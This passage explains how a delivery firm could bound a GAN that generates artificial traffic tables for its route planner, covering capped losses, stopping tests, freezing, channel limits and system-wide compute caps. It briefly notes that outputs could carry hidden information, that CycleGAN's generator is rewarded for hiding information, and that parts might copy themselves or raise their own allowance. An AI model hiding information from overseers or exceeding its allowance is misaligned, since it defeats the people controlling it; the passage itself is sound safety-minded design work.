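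A GAN inside a larger system can use similar limits. Suppose the delivery firm wants to test its route planner on artificial days of traffic. A generator produces tables of speeds for 500 roads in each of 24 hours, and a discriminator compares these tables with real records.

The firm fixes the size of both networks and trains them for 100,000 rounds on one computer. The loss caps the payoff and adds a small penalty on large scores. The networks may never settle, and training could end when the generator is performing badly, so the firm saves a copy of the generator every 1,000 rounds.

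Next, it needs a rule for when to stop. The discriminator is a poor test because the two networks have adapted to each other, so the firm trains a new classifier to test each saved copy in turn. The firm accepts the first copy for which the classifier is right at most 55% of the time on 1,000 unseen tables. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a typical sampling error of about 1.6 points.

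If even the best possible classifier was right only 55% of the time, the frequency of any kind of day could differ by at most 10 percentage points between the real and artificial data. Floods that close roads on 2% of real days could still be missing entirely from the artificial data, so the firm should count rare but important days separately. An ordinary classifier may also miss differences that a better one would find.

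Repeated testing is itself a search, and it can find a copy that passes by luck. If each inadequate copy had an independent 1% chance of passing this way, the chance that at least one of 100 passed would be 63%. The firm should hold back some records for a final test that it runs only once.

After the final test, the firm freezes both networks, so their abilities stop changing. The generator slowly goes out of date because roads and traffic continue to change. When the firm retrains it, the same limits should apply.

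Finally, the generator's tables go only to the simulator, and each entry must be a whole number from 0 to 120 kilometres per hour. This prevents the generator from acting on anything else, but 12,000 such numbers can still carry about 83,000 bits, enough for several pages of hidden text. Rounding speeds to the nearest ten reduces this to about 44,000 bits. Unlike CycleGAN's generator, this one is not rewarded for hiding information.

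| Measure | Sense of "unbounded" it addresses | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| A loss with a maximum payoff, and a penalty on large scores | Unbounded payoff | Effort spent on small gains |
| 100,000 rounds with fixed networks on one computer | No resting point, by ending training without making it settle; escalating ability | What the networks learn in that time |
| Stopping at 55% on a fresh test | Escalating ability | Rare events and differences the test misses |
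| Freezing both networks | No resting point; escalating ability | Errors that other systems can exploit |
| Speeds only, sent only to the simulator | Open-ended means | Information hidden in the speeds |

### From limited parts to a limited whole

These measures limit the pair, but the routing system around it could still optimise without limit. Suppose the planner can order a new generator whenever its routes do badly in tests. A thousand generators trained for 100,000 rounds each would use 100 million rounds in total, even though each one stays within the cap. The firm has to limit the number of generators ordered as well as the rounds used to train each one.

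The planner can also exploit a frozen generator's errors if it searches too hard. For example, if it tries a million routes on the same artificial days, it may settle on a road that the generator wrongly leaves clear every Friday. Limiting the number of routes it tries, or testing the final route on real traffic records, would address this.

Limits on the computation of each part add up to a limit on the whole system, provided that no part can start copies of itself or raise its own allowance. Under those conditions, ten parts that may each use one hour of computing time will use at most ten hours in total. The cap also stops limiting the contest if engineers raise it whenever one network falls behind.

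Limits on means are easier to apply to the whole system than to a single part, because if the system has no internet connection, none of its parts has one. Restricting a single part's channel is less reliable. The generator can send speeds only to the simulator, but the planner learns from the simulator and sends routes to drivers, so an error in the artificial traffic can still send a real van down the wrong road.
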